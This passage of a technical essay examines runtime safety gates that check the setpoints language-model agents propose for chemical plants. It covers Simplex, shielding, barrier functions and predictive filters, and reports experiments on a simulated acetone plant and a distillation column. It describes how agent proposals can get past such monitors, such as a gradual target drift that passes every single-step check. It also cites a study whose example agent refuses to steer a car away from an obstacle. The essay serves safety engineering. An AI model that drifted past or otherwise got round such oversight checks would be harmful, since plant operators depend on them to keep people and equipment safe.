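so the gate admits the proposal only up to a level of 80 − 12.5 = 67.5%. From there, the level reaches 72.5% after 15 minutes and peaks at exactly 80%. The value of 72.5% is the edge of the safe set for an inflow of 70 m³/h. The gate has found that edge without anyone having to map the set.

A longer forecast at constant inflow is a poor substitute. With a horizon of one hour, the gate would refuse to hold 70 m³/h above a level of 60%, although holding is safe up to 67.5%. Nor does the 30-minute forecast always err in the same direction:

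| Inflow to hold for 15 min | Highest level admitted, 30 min at constant inflow | Highest level admitted, with back-off |
|---|---|---|
| 55 m³/h | 77.5% | 78.75% |
| 60 m³/h | 75% | 76.25% |
| 65 m³/h | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| 70 m³/h | 70% | 67.5% |

The simple forecast is stricter than necessary at low inflows and too lenient at the highest inflow, where an error does the most damage. A test on this tank using only moderate inflows would not reveal the problem.

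### Four designs from control engineering

Control engineers worked on this problem long before language models, because they also wanted to use fast or clever controllers that nobody could verify.

The Simplex architecture was an early answer. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software during operation. It pairs the untrusted controller with a simple trusted one, and a monitor decides which of the two is in charge. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) gives a typical switching rule: the trusted controller takes over when

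$$1-s^{\top}Ps\le \Delta_{\min}.$$

Here $s$ is the system's deviation from its desired state, and the matrix $P$ describes an ellipsoid inside the safe region. The expression $s^{\top}Ps$ is 0 at the centre and 1 at the edge, so $\Delta_{\min}$ sets how early the switch happens. For the tank, the trusted controller could be a few lines of code that reduce the inflow by 5 m³/h every 15 minutes. The monitor would use the safe levels worked out above.

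The untrusted controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a collision-avoidance system that the US Air Force added to its F-16 fighters in 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn and the aircraft went into a dive. The system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It worked without any explanation of why the pilot had stopped responding, and a monitor around an AI agent can likewise work without an explanation of the agent's behavior.

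Shielding came out of formal verification, where researchers published a method for synthesising shields in 2015 (cited in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applied it to learning agents. Engineers write the safety requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time, such as "the inlet never opens while the drain is closed". Software uses this requirement and a simplified model with a finite number of states to calculate in advance which actions keep the requirement satisfiable in each state. The shield then blocks or corrects all other actions during operation. According to the 2017 paper, the main drawback is that someone must supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when.

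A control barrier function turns the distance to a limit into a speed limit. For the tank, let $b = 80 - L$. The filter requires

$$\frac{db}{dt}\ge -\alpha b,\qquad\text{which means}\qquad q\le 50+\alpha(80-L),$$

and picks the inflow closest to the agent's proposal that satisfies it. With $\alpha = 1$ per hour, the agent may use 70 m³/h up to a level of 60%, 60 m³/h at 70%, and 50 m³/h at 80%. That is safe but cautious. With $\alpha = 2$ per hour, the agent may use 70 m³/h up to 70%. If it does so for 15 minutes, the level reaches 75% and the filter demands at most 60 m³/h, but the step limit allows nothing below 65. The filter has no answer. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* reports the same trouble from its experiments: the optimisation was sensitive to its parameters and often had no solution near the safety boundary.

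Predictive safety filters avoid this by planning. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, proposed a filter that searches at every step for a whole sequence of actions:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_{\text{agent}}-u_0\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\;\; x_i\in X,\;\; u_i\in U,\;\; x_N\in S_T .$$

The first action $u_0$ should be as close as possible to the agent's proposal. The rest of the sequence is a backup plan that must keep states and inputs within their limits ($X$ and $U$) and end in a terminal safe set $S_T$, where a known controller can keep the plant safe. If such a plan exists after the agent's proposed action, the filter passes that action unchanged.

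At a tank level of 70% and an inflow of 70 m³/h, the filter cannot allow another 15 minutes at 70 m³/h, so it searches for the nearest inflow $v$ that it can allow. Holding $v$ for 15 minutes and then reducing it in steps of 5 m³/h raises the level by $v-57.5$ points, for any $v$ between 65 and 70. The level may rise by only 10 points, so the filter sends 67.5 m³/h. If the search finds no plan at a later step, the filter carries out the rest of the last plan it found and then hands over to the terminal controller. With a perfect model, that plan is still valid, so a safe command is always available. Wabersich and Zeilinger demonstrated the method on a simulated pendulum, a much simpler system than a chemical plant.

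| Design | What engineers must supply | What it guarantees if that is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A trusted controller and the region from which it can recover the plant | The plant stays in the region, if the monitor switches in time |
| Shielding | A finite model of the plant and a requirement in temporal logic | The plant never violates the requirement |
| Barrier function | The function, the plant's equations and a suitable $\alpha$ | The plant stays within the limit while a permitted action satisfies the condition |
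| Predictive filter | A model for forecasts and a terminal safe set | The plant stays within its limits from the first successful plan onwards |

All four guarantees hold for any agent because none of the designs depends on how the agent chooses its actions, but the designs differ in the resources they require. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), which develops a version of Simplex, favours Simplex on hardware with little computing power because barrier filters must solve an optimisation during operation and can chatter (switch rapidly back and forth). For a setpoint that changes every 15 minutes, computing time should matter less than the effort of building a good model.

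Kim and colleagues point out that filters relying on a backup can stop an agent whose own plan is safe, because they check whether the plant could still retreat. For example, a change from one product to another may be safe to complete but not to abandon halfway. The tank's test, which Kim and colleagues call model predictive shielding, would block this change because it only checks for a safe retreat starting at the next decision. A newer method called gatekeeper also checks later times for switching to the backup and could find that the plant can retreat safely once the change is complete.

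### Applying the designs to language-model agents

Gatekeeper has to simulate the agent's actions over the whole period. For a conventional controller, that means running its code. A language model may choose different actions each time, so its later actions are unknown until it produces them. A gate for a language model agent can either check one decision at a time or require a complete schedule of setpoints and hold the agent to it.

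Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, build a shield for agents that work through software tools. Engineers describe the situation with a few true-or-false conditions, such as whether the agent is in a protected directory, and the shield lists the permitted tool calls for each combination. From logs of earlier runs, the method estimates how often each call leads to each outcome, adds a margin for the limited data, and calculates the highest probability of harm that any agent behind the shield could cause within a fixed number of steps. Because the result covers any such agent, it stays valid when someone replaces the language model. In the paper's sandbox tests, seven controllers produced no unsafe outcome in 1,050 episodes.

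The statistical margin is large. With 100 combinations of situation and action, three possible outcomes for each, and 95% confidence, the paper's formula implies that an action that never caused harm in 1,000 recorded uses could still have a nearly 7% chance of causing it on each use, unless engineers can rule out harm as a possible outcome. Few plants could supply a thousand examples of every action in every relevant condition. Knowledge of the physics, such as a mass balance for the tank, narrows the range of outcomes much more than such records do.

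Two of the paper's assumptions also fail in a plant, though they are reasonable for a file system. Baheri and Wei assume that the agent can always halt safely, and that nothing changes between the shield blocking one proposal and the agent producing another. In the tank at 70 m³/h, the level rises by a third of a percentage point per minute while the agent prepares a proposal, and halting the agent leaves the inlet open.

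Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, start from that second problem. Their example is an agent that refuses to steer a car away from an obstacle. They trained a small language model to estimate how close the system will come to failure if the agent does its best from now on:

$$V=\max_{\text{policy}}\;\min_{t\ge 0}\;(\text{distance to failure at time } t).$$

States with $V\ge 0$ form the largest safe set. A related score rates each proposed action, and when the score is too low, the filter substitutes its own action. Pandya and colleagues tested the filter in simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance. Because it learns its estimates, the filter can work on systems that have no written equations, but it lacks the proof that comes with the older designs. In a plant, an engineer could use it as an early warning and leave the final decision to a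 gate with a physical model.

*An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest industrial case. Language-model agents tune the controllers of a laboratory machine that pulls a flexible web over rollers. Before a new setting reaches the machine, a simulation must show that the motor commands and their rates of change stay within limits, that performance improves, and that the error stays tolerable for the worst case in a range of model parameters. The published check has no terminal condition, so its approval covers only the simulated period.

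Other work is still at the proposal stage. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends a Simplex-style loop for physical systems that use large pretrained models, and *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) applies the idea to changes that agents propose to cloud infrastructure. According to *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), barrier functions can work inside a language model's planning loop without preventing it from finishing its tasks, if the system's dynamics are modelled accurately enough.

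Du and Chan suggest a different route to a guarantee. They treat a language model's mistakes as a bounded disturbance to the setpoint. If the controlled plant responds to bounded disturbances with bounded deviations, the mistakes can move it only a limited amount. They present this as a template rather than a theorem, and it does not cover every plant. The tank, for example, accumulates errors when no controller regulates its level, so an inflow that is wrong by 1 m³/h moves the level by 24 points in a day. Limiting the size of each mistake is then not enough, and the gate also has to check the level itself.

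### When the forecast is wrong

Every forecast so far assumed that the drain removes 50 m³/h. Suppose a partial blockage has reduced this to 45 m³/h, but the gate still uses 50 m³/h in its forecast. At a level of 67.5%, it allows another 15 minutes at 70 m³/h because it forecasts a peak of 80%. The level rises by 6.25 points in those 15 minutes, then by 5, 3.75, 2.5 and 1.25 points as the inflow falls to 45 m³/h, and peaks at 86.25%. A 10% error in one parameter has used up 6.25 of the 15 points between the operating limit and the trip. The hazard study reserved all 15 points for a sudden 15 m³ from the upstream unit, which would now take the tank past its trip.

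Engineers can plan for this by requiring the back-off to work for every drain rate between 45 and 50 m³/h. The worst case adds 18.75 percentage points, so the gate may admit the proposal only up to 61.25%. Wabersich and Zeilinger generalize this approach. They assume that the true state lies in a tube around the forecast, and their filter tightens the limits as the tube widens over time. The tube contains the true path only with a chosen probability, so the guarantee is also probabilistic.

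The allowance for clogging must have a limit. If the drain could clog so badly that it removed less than 40 m³/h, even the lowest permitted inflow would eventually fill the tank, and no state would be safe indefinitely. A gate on the agent's commands cannot protect against that fault, so the trip has to.

A small error in the model can also leave the filter without a solution. In *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), Wabersich and Zeilinger add a second optimisation that always has a solution, because it penalises exceeding the limits instead of forbidding it. This optimisation steers the system back towards states in which the original filter works.

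Comparing the forecast with what happens can reveal the error early. Vyas and colleagues recommend such monitoring for actions that unfold slowly. In the tank example, the forecast level after 15 minutes was 72.5%, but the measured level is 73.75%. If the sensor is accurate, the 1.25-point difference shows that more liquid is entering or less is leaving than the model assumes. The gate can then start the back-off and stop admitting proposals until someone corrects the model.

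Vyas and Mercangöz did not face these problems, since their digital twin was an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its true state and hidden faults. They chose this to compare methods of checking without the effect of model error. A gate in a real plant would have to estimate which pump is failing and by how much before it could make the same forecast. It would also need recent data, because at 70 m³/h a level reading that is six minutes old is two points too low. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists fresh state estimates among the conditions for any safety filter, along with feasible corrective actions and a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

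### What to send after a rejection

The simplest response to a rejected proposal is to keep the last setpoint, which is often right in a steady plant. The evidence-checking gate in the acetone study does this when the agent has used up its attempts. But for the tank at 70 m³/h, keeping the last setpoint has the same effect as approving the proposal the gate has just rejected. Engineers therefore need to test "no action" as they would any other proposed action.

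The gate can also prompt the agent to try again. Vyas and colleagues advise telling the agent which limit it would have crossed, by how much and through which actuator, because a specific answer leads to a usable proposal sooner than a bare refusal. Their framework allows a fixed number of attempts and then passes control to an engineered fallback. Checking a proposal against a list of rules takes almost no time, so the agent can make many attempts, but each simulation takes longer. During three retries of two minutes each, the tank's level would rise by another two points.

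Sending the nearest safe value, as a predictive filter does, saves time. This works for a single setpoint such as the inflow, but the ingredients in a recipe have to change together, so the gate would have to scale every command in proportion or reject the whole set. The gate also has to report the value it sent to the agent, or the agent will plan its next step from an inflow of 70 m³/h when the actual inflow is 67.5 m³/h.

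For most supervisory agents, the safest arrangement is probably to store a tested back-off with every command the gate admits. If a later command is rejected, an answer arrives late or the model crashes, the same prepared sequence runs, and nobody has to devise one while the level is rising. A sudden fault can still put the plant in a state where no prepared sequence works. For four fault scenarios in the acetone plant, all involving a loss of condenser cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted action that would have led to recovery. The gate can then at best choose the action that delays the trip longest, which gives an operator time to intervene.

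## What experiments show about gates on AI agents

Vyas and Mercangöz compared their gates in 20 fault scenarios on the simulated acetone plant. Ten have a single fault, such as a stopped pump, a leaking drum or a pressure sensor that reads too low. The other ten combine two or three faults. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios end in a plant stop. In those 18, the faults last until at least ten minutes after the plant would have stopped, so an agent cannot succeed by waiting.

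The agents ran on four small language models: OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and three open-weight models, Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, where "B" stands for billions of parameters. Each agent faced every scenario once under each of five arrangements. In the first, the software sent the agent's first executable proposal to the plant after checking only that the commands existed and were within their permitted ranges. In the second, another call to the same language model judged the proposal. In the third, the digital twin simulated each proposal. The last two used the evidence-checking gate, once without its 30-minute forecast and once with it.

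### What the agent has to put on record

The evidence-checking gate follows *ADMITBench*, which starts from the point that a correct diagnosis does not make the recommended action safe. An agent may correctly identify a leaking drum and still propose something that it has no authority to do, or that empties the drum faster. The framework's tests, called ADMIT, therefore assess the proposed action itself. Vyas and Mercangöz used five of them:

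| Test | What it checks | Example in the acetone plant |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The record is complete and valid | An attempt to bypass a protective function fails here |
| T1 | The evidence is in the plant's log and suits the command | Opening the blowdown valve requires evidence about the pressure |
| T2 | The record names the relevant hazard | The hazard corresponds to one of the plant's interlocks |
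| T3 | Authority, operating mode, procedure, confidence and reversibility | Nobody may change a setpoint after a trip |
| T4 | A 30-minute forecast | The predicted path must not cross a protective limit |

Tests T0 to T3 need no model of the plant's physics, but someone has to write down which evidence and which procedure each command requires. In a separate trial, Vyas and Mercangöz programmed a test agent to make an inadmissible proposal in each of the 20 scenarios. The tests blocked 12 proposals: four at T0, six at T1 and two at T3. The other eight passed, so a record can pass the tests and still support a bad action.

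*ADMITBench* adds two steps. T5 ranks the admissible actions by usefulness, and T6 keeps evidence for an audit. *ADMITBench* is an early release with plant descriptions from a single project, and its conclusion recommends tests on descriptions written by other people. The acetone study does not provide that independence, because Vyas and Mercangöz helped write both papers.

### Stops with and without validation

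The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios. In the first four rows, the agent made one decision when a fault appeared and another only if a new top-priority alarm sounded or another pump failed. In the last row, it could make a decision every five minutes while the monitoring software detected a fault.

| Model | No validation | Model as judge | Digital twin | T0–T3 | T0–T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
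| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

With the three stronger models, validated agents cut the stops from 18 to between 5 and 8. The same agents without validation cut them to 7 when they decided once per fault. Most of the improvement therefore came from having an agent that could start a standby pump. The gates changed the count by two at most, and since each combination ran only once, differences that small may be chance.

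Vyas and Mercangöz report savings of $209,000 to $265,000 for these validated agents, but the savings mostly reflect the number of stops, each of which is assumed to cost $20,000. The plant without an agent stopped 18 times, which accounts for $360,000 of the $399,080 by which it did worse than a plant without faults.

Validation made more difference when GPT-5 nano could intervene repeatedly. Either the digital twin or tests T0 to T3 cut the number of stops from nine to five. In one scenario, the drum that collects condensed acetone was leaking, and the unchecked agent lowered the drum's level setpoint. The level controller then withdrew more liquid, and the plant stopped about 23 minutes into the run, compared with 46 minutes without an agent. The plan that passed the digital twin's check instead reduced the feed and raised the temperature setpoint at the top of the column, so the column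 needed less liquid from the drum and the level held until the leak ended.

The gates may have helped more here because an agent that makes more decisions has more chances to do harm. The comparison between the two GPT-5 nano rows is rough, however, because a language model also made the diagnosis in the runs with repeated decisions, while fixed rules made it in the other runs.

The largest drop in the table, from 13 stops to 7, was for Llama 3.2 3B with tests T0 to T3. Most of the six stops avoided were probably in the four scenarios with a single stopped pump. In those scenarios, the unvalidated agent issued no command at all, so there were no dangerous commands for a gate to block. When the agent had to fill in an action record and received specific reasons for each rejection, it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes of the fault. Vyas and Mercangöz caution that they cannot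 separate the effect of the tests from that of the action record, the feedback and the planning stage that came with them.

### Judges and forecasts

Using a language model as the judge had no consistent benefit. It removed one stop for GPT-5 nano with single decisions, but added two for Llama 3.2 3B and two for GPT-5 nano with repeated decisions. In the last case the judge admitted some proposals that led to trips and rejected others that could have helped. A judge built on the same model as the agent is likely to make the same mistakes, and it cannot calculate how a command will affect the drum level.

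Giving the agent more information did not consistently improve the results either. Vyas and Mercangöz took six scenarios in which GPT-5 nano had failed and added further information, including an operating manual and descriptions of the process dynamics. In several trials, both GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini kept proposing to return more liquid to the column while the drum that supplied it was running empty.

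More surprisingly, the digital twin helped little when the agent made a single decision. Because the twin matched the plant exactly, its forecasts missed only events scheduled for later. Yet with the three stronger models, the plant stopped seven times, the same number as without validation. A forecast can show that a proposal will fail but cannot supply a better one. In the runs with repeated decisions, where the twin did help, the agent's first proposal met the gate's standard for full recovery in only 3% of decisions. The rest depended on further attempts or on choosing the least harmful proposal.

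Some faults also had few effective remedies. The search covered standby pumps, the feed, the blowdown valve, emergency cooling and the temperature setpoints at both ends of the column, and found no single remedy for the four condenser faults. It did not cover combinations, so a recovery may still exist. Three scenarios with a leaking drum were nearly as hard. Most arrangements failed in all seven scenarios, which probably explains why 13 of the table's 25 cells contain a 7.

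Adding T4's forecast to the other tests increased the stops in three of the five rows and reduced them in one. T4 may increase stops because, if the plant will trip within 20 minutes whatever the agent does, it rejects even a proposal that would delay the trip until an operator arrives, and the gate then sends nothing. The digital twin's rule avoids this by comparing each proposal with taking no action.

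The tests also increased the amount of text the model had to process. For GPT-5 nano with single decisions, the 20 scenarios used about 0.9 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) without validation, 4.8 million with T0 to T3 and 8.0 million with T0 to T4. The expense was trivial, as Vyas and Mercangöz paid $1.58 for all 100 of these runs, but in a plant the time needed to process the extra text matters more.

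### An agent above a distillation column

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) tests a gate during normal operation, when no equipment has failed and the agent's task is to choose good targets for a simulated column that separates two liquids. The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher and covers one column, but its comparisons isolate the gate's effect more clearly than those in the acetone study.

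The top product should contain 99% of the lighter component and the bottom product 1%. Every five minutes, an agent built on the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposes a target for each product's composition, and a model predictive controller adjusts the flows. The controller uses a linear model, in which the column responds in proportion to each adjustment. This is roughly true near the conditions for which engineers derived the model. Rosenthal ran the controller alone with fixed targets, then with the agent supplying the targets, and finally with a gate between the two.

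The gate copies the column's state, simulates 30 minutes with the proposed targets and checks nine limits on purities, liquid levels, flows and actuator range. If the simulation breaks a limit, the gate substitutes the last targets it accepted. If it has accepted none yet, the run ends.

Rosenthal scored each run by adding up the deviation from the specification over time, so a composition that is off by 0.01 for 30 minutes adds 0.3. Across 16 operating points away from normal, and without the gate, the results for the worst runs (the 95th percentile) differed sharply between two tasks:

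| Task | Controller alone | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the specification at a new operating point | 162.08 | 58.55 |
| Holding the specification after the feed changes | 0.38 | 3.90 |

The agent reduced the error by nearly two thirds on the first task and made it about ten times larger on the second. Rosenthal's explanation is that the controller's linear model fits poorly when the column starts far from its target, so a supervisor can help by choosing intermediate targets. When the column is already at its specification, the model is accurate, and the agent can do no better than leave the target unchanged.

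The loss is better established than the gain. Rosenthal repeated the experiment with a second model, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super, and it also did worse than the controller at holding the specification, by a factor of 1.7 to 2.0. On the first task, only 33 of Nemotron's 800 runs finished. About 416 of DeepSeek's 800 runs on that task also failed. If DeepSeek's error figures cover only the runs that finished, as Nemotron's do, part of its advantage may come from leaving out the hardest cases. Rosenthal also didn't test a nonlinear or regularly retuned controller, either of which might have closed the gap without a language model.

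### A specification on the limit

In 250 further runs, most of them with the gate, Rosenthal counted 590 interventions. Of these, 534 occurred because the gate's upper limit on the purity of the top product was 99%, the same as the product's specification.

After a change in the feed, the controller let the purity settle 0.000036 to 0.00063 above its target. The forecast therefore broke the limit even when the agent proposed exactly the right target. At the normal operating point, the gate blocked 11 of 12 proposals in every run of three of the five scenarios. At one operating point with a low feed rate, the gate rejected the specification itself at the first decision. It had no earlier target to fall back on, so all 50 runs ended there. The agent without a gate had behaved well at this operating point.

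The tank would have the same trouble if its target level and the gate's limit were both 80%, because every ripple would count as a violation. Rosenthal recommends keeping the target inside the limit by more than the controller's usual overshoot. The purity limit also looks like a product specification that ended up in a table of safety limits, since a top product that is 0.06 percentage points purer than ordered wastes some energy but would hardly endanger anyone.

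In 318 of the 590 interventions, the agent had proposed something other than the specification, and the gate restored the specification. As a side effect, this reduced the typical error after a 20% drop in feed at the normal operating point from 0.198 to 0.061. In another 221 interventions, the gate blocked the specification and then substituted the same specification. In the remaining 51, it ended the run.

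This only weakly supports the gate as a safety device. In the heavily blocked scenarios, the agent had no influence on the column from the second decision onwards, and an operator could have had the same benefit by switching the agent off. If engineers moved the target away from the limit, as they should, many of the agent's poor proposals would probably pass the gate, because they were bad for the product but not unsafe.

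Before these runs, Rosenthal predicted in writing that the gate would hardly intervene at the normal operating point. The paper reports that this prediction failed in three of five scenarios. The gate intercepted 100% of unsafe proposals among the 1,839 it checked, but the paper acknowledges that this figure could mislead. Proposals were counted as unsafe based on the gate's own forecasts, so the figure confirms only that the records are consistent.

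### A drift that passes every check

The agent's worst failure occurred at an operating point with a high feed rate, after the feed rose by a further 20%. The disturbance changed the composition of the products, and in 6 of 10 runs without a gate the agent adopted the changed composition as its new target. The controller moved towards that target, the column drifted further, and the agent adjusted the target again. In one run, the lighter component reached 69% of the bottom product instead of the intended 1%.

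The gate did not stop the drift at first, because each early proposal was close to the column's present state and the forecast showed the column staying within all nine limits for 30 minutes. The danger came from the agent's later targets, which a forecast of one proposal does not include. The gate began to block proposals only when the drift had brought the column close to a limit.

Suppose an agent chooses the setpoint for the tank's level controller, which should be 60%. A disturbance raises the level to 62%, and the agent adopts 62% as the setpoint. The next disturbance raises it to 64%, and so on. A gate with a limit of 80% accepts every setpoint up to 80%, then rejects 82% and substitutes the last accepted value, 80%. The tank stays 20 points above the level the operators wanted and no longer has room for ordinary disturbances, so if the upstream unit shuts down and sends its 15 m³,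 the level reaches the trip.

The column behaved the same way. With the gate, the median error at this operating point fell from 6.40 to 0.486, and the 95th percentile from 11.46 to 0.774. But the substitute target had drifted along with the agent, and none of the runs that Rosenthal examined, with or without the gate, returned to within 0.001 of the specification during the hour. In an earlier round of tests, the gate blocked some of the agent's attempts to go back, in one case because such an abrupt change would have required a negative flow. A repeat of the tests did not reproduce this.

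Adding one sentence to the prompt helped more than the gate did. The original instructions told the agent to minimise the error without making clear that the error was the distance from the operators' specification. After Rosenthal clarified this, none of ten runs drifted, and the median error without a gate was 0.126. The gate is still necessary, because nobody knew about the ambiguity until the agent had failed. Engineers could also use the cumulative limit in the action envelope to guard against this kind of failure. If the limit counts the net distance from the operators' original target, it would stop a slow drift long before the column came near a physical limit.

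### Second attempts and additional commands

Both studies depend on what happens after a rejection. Vyas and colleagues examined this more directly in simulations of a four-tank mixing unit and a stirred reactor, with ten runs for each fault. GPT-4.1-mini recovered the mixing unit in every run, and GPT-4o-mini in 85% of runs. GPT-4.1-mini recovered the reactor in 28 of 30 runs, and GPT-4o-mini in 23. The researchers counted a run as a failure if the engineered fallback had to take over, even when it kept the reactor going, so a failed run was not necessarily unsafe.

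Feedback corrected some mistakes but not others. When the reactor's cooling valve stuck nearly closed, GPT-4.1-mini needed about two further attempts on average but recovered in all ten runs. GPT-4o-mini recovered in four, each time on the first attempt, and in the other runs it kept making proposals that failed the simulation. Vyas and colleagues conclude that retries help with temporary errors but cannot make up for a model's inability to identify which component has failed.

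In the mixing unit, neither model left out a valve or pump that the recovery needed. GPT-4o-mini's wrong commands were all additional ones. When the main pump was degraded, it chose the correct bypass but also switched on the degraded pump. A gate that allows commands only to equipment on the chosen recovery path would prevent this error without any simulation.

In a hardware test, the agents that Li and colleagues built tuned the controllers of the roll-to-roll machine, subject to the simulation check. The root-mean-square error fell by 55.7% for web tension and by 82.4% for web speed. These results show that useful changes can pass such a check on a laboratory machine, but they don't measure how often the check stops harmful changes.

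### What simulation leaves open

The experiments support a gate most strongly where the agent is weak or acts often. They give little reason to expect that a gate will improve a capable agent, and some reason to fear that a badly designed one will block useful actions. The fallback affected the outcome as much as the test that triggered it. In the acetone plant, sending nothing could cause a trip, and in the distillation column, the substitute action preserved the agent's drift.

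These experiments do not show how often such a gate would fail in a real plant. After Rosenthal changed the prompt, ten runs finished without a drift. If those runs had been independent, the result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence, but all ten followed numerically identical paths, so they were not independent. The 20 chosen scenarios also do not represent the faults that a plant will meet. Vyas and colleagues point out that a digital twin can test an action only against faults that somebody has already modelled.

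Another limitation is that the acetone plant's clock stopped during decisions, so it is unknown how many of the reported recoveries would succeed if it kept running. If nobody intervenes, 18 scenarios stop the plant, nine of them less than 15 minutes after the first fault. Confirming the fault and waiting for a decision from Mistral 7B with the digital twin, the slowest arrangement, could take almost nine minutes. That would leave at most about six minutes for the action to work in those nine scenarios.

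Rosenthal's gate, like the digital twin, had the simulated plant's exact state and equations. It reacted to purities a few hundred-thousandths above the limit, a difference that a real composition analyser would probably not detect. The safety layer on the Korean test plant used real sensors, but it checked commands against fixed rules and made no forecast. A forecast in a real plant would have to start from a limited number of imperfect measurements.

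## What it means for a plant and an action to be observable

A plant is observable when engineers or software can work out its condition from measurements, even when some are wrong, late or missing. The observability of an action depends on what people can see and check. A plant can have one kind of observability without the other. For example, the software may have a tank's level exactly right while nobody notices what the agent is doing with the inflow, or weeks of the agent's decisions may be fully logged but all rely on a wrong level.

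### When measurements determine a plant's condition

The engineer Rudolf Kalman defined observability mathematically around 1960. A system is observable if its measurements over some period, together with its known inputs, fit only one starting state. If two states would produce the same measurements, no analysis can tell them apart.

Linear systems have a short test for observability. Suppose the state $x$ follows $dx/dt = Ax + Bu$, where $u$ is the known input, and the sensor measures $y = Cx$. For two state variables, the test uses a matrix with $C$ as its first row and $CA$ as its second. The first row describes how the state affects the current reading, and the second describes how it affects the reading's rate of change. The system is observable if the matrix has rank 2, meaning that neither row is a multiple of the other.

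In the tank, the two variables could be the level $L$ and the drain rate $d$, which stays constant unless the drain clogs. With a known inflow $q$ and only a level sensor,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix}L\\ d\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\ 0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}L\\ d\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0\end{pmatrix}q,\qquad \begin{pmatrix}C\\ CA\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\ 0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

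The rank is 2, so the drain rate can also be calculated from the level readings. If the inflow is 50 m³/h and the level rises from 60% to 61.25% in 15 minutes, the tank is gaining 5 m³/h, so the drain must be removing only 45 m³/h.

A flow meter on the drain would not be enough as the only sensor. In that case $C=(0\;\;1)$ and $CA=(0\;\;0)$, so the rank is 1. The drain removes 50 m³/h whether the tank is 30% or 90% full, so measuring its flow gives no information about the level.

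The test gives a yes or no answer, but in practice observability also depends on the time between readings, because the readings are noisy. If each level reading may be off by ±0.5 points, two readings taken 15 minutes apart can misjudge the drain rate by up to 4 m³/h, which is almost as much as the clog reduces it. Taking the readings an hour apart reduces the maximum error to 1 m³/h, but at an inflow of 70 m³/h the level rises by 20 points in that hour.

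Software called a state estimator does this work continuously. It uses a model to predict the next measurements and corrects its estimate when the real ones differ. Help Net Security's *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (2026) describes a defence agent that researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden built on this principle. The agent protects a replica of an industrial network from an intruder whose progress it cannot observe directly. In each interval it receives only six packet counts, which it uses to update 500 guesses about the state of the network. It performed better than two agents that used the raw counts, and nearly as well as a baseline agent that had the full state.

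However, the KTH agent updates its guesses using a model of how the attacker behaves, so an attacker who behaves differently could mislead it. The tank's estimator has the same weakness, because it can infer the drain rate from the level only if it assumes the level sensor is right.

### A level sensor that reads five points low

Now suppose the drain reliably removes 50 m³/h but the level sensor has a constant error $b$, so that it shows $L+b$. The two unknowns are $L$ and $b$. The matrix has the rows $(1\;\;1)$ and $(0\;\;0)$, and its rank is 1. A tank at 67.5% with an accurate sensor produces the same readings as a tank at 72.5% with a sensor that reads five points low, so even a more capable AI model could not tell the two apart from the data.

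The gate with the back-off test admits another 15 minutes at 70 m³/h up to a level of 67.5%. If the sensor shows 67.5% but the true level is 72.5%, the following happens:

| Time (min) | Inflow (m³/h) | Reading at the end | True level at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 70 | 72.50% | 77.50% |
| 15–30 | 65 | 76.25% | 81.25% |
| 30–45 | 60 | 78.75% | 83.75% |
| 45–60 | 55 | 80.00% | 85.00% |

The tank peaks at 85%, five points above its operating limit, while the display shows it reaching exactly 80%. Comparing the forecast with the measurements exposed the clogged drain earlier, but it doesn't reveal this error because both start from the same false level and therefore agree at every step.

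Engineers who know how large the error can be may allow for it. If the sensor can read up to $e$ points low, the highest admissible reading falls to

$$67.5-e = 67.5-5 = 62.5\%.$$

At that reading the true level is at most 67.5%, and the tank peaks at no more than 80%. If the drain rate could also be anywhere between 45 and 50 m³/h, the earlier limit of 61.25% drops to 56.25%. The allowance reduces usable capacity, because a tank with an accurate sensor would now peak at 75% instead of 80%. A tank that must not run dry needs a similar allowance for a sensor that reads too high.

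The five-point allowance also needs a basis, such as calibration records. A sensor that can be off by one point after calibration and drift by half a point a month will stay within five points for eight months. After that, its error may exceed the gate's allowance unless a technician recalibrates the sensor or the allowance grows with time.

The trip matters more when the level reading may be wrong. If the true level is 85%, a sudden 15 m³ from the upstream unit would fill the tank to the rim, so the trip has to close the inlet while the level is still rising. If the trip used the faulty sensor instead of its own, it would act at a reading of 95%, when the true level was already 100%.

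### A tower filled to 158 feet

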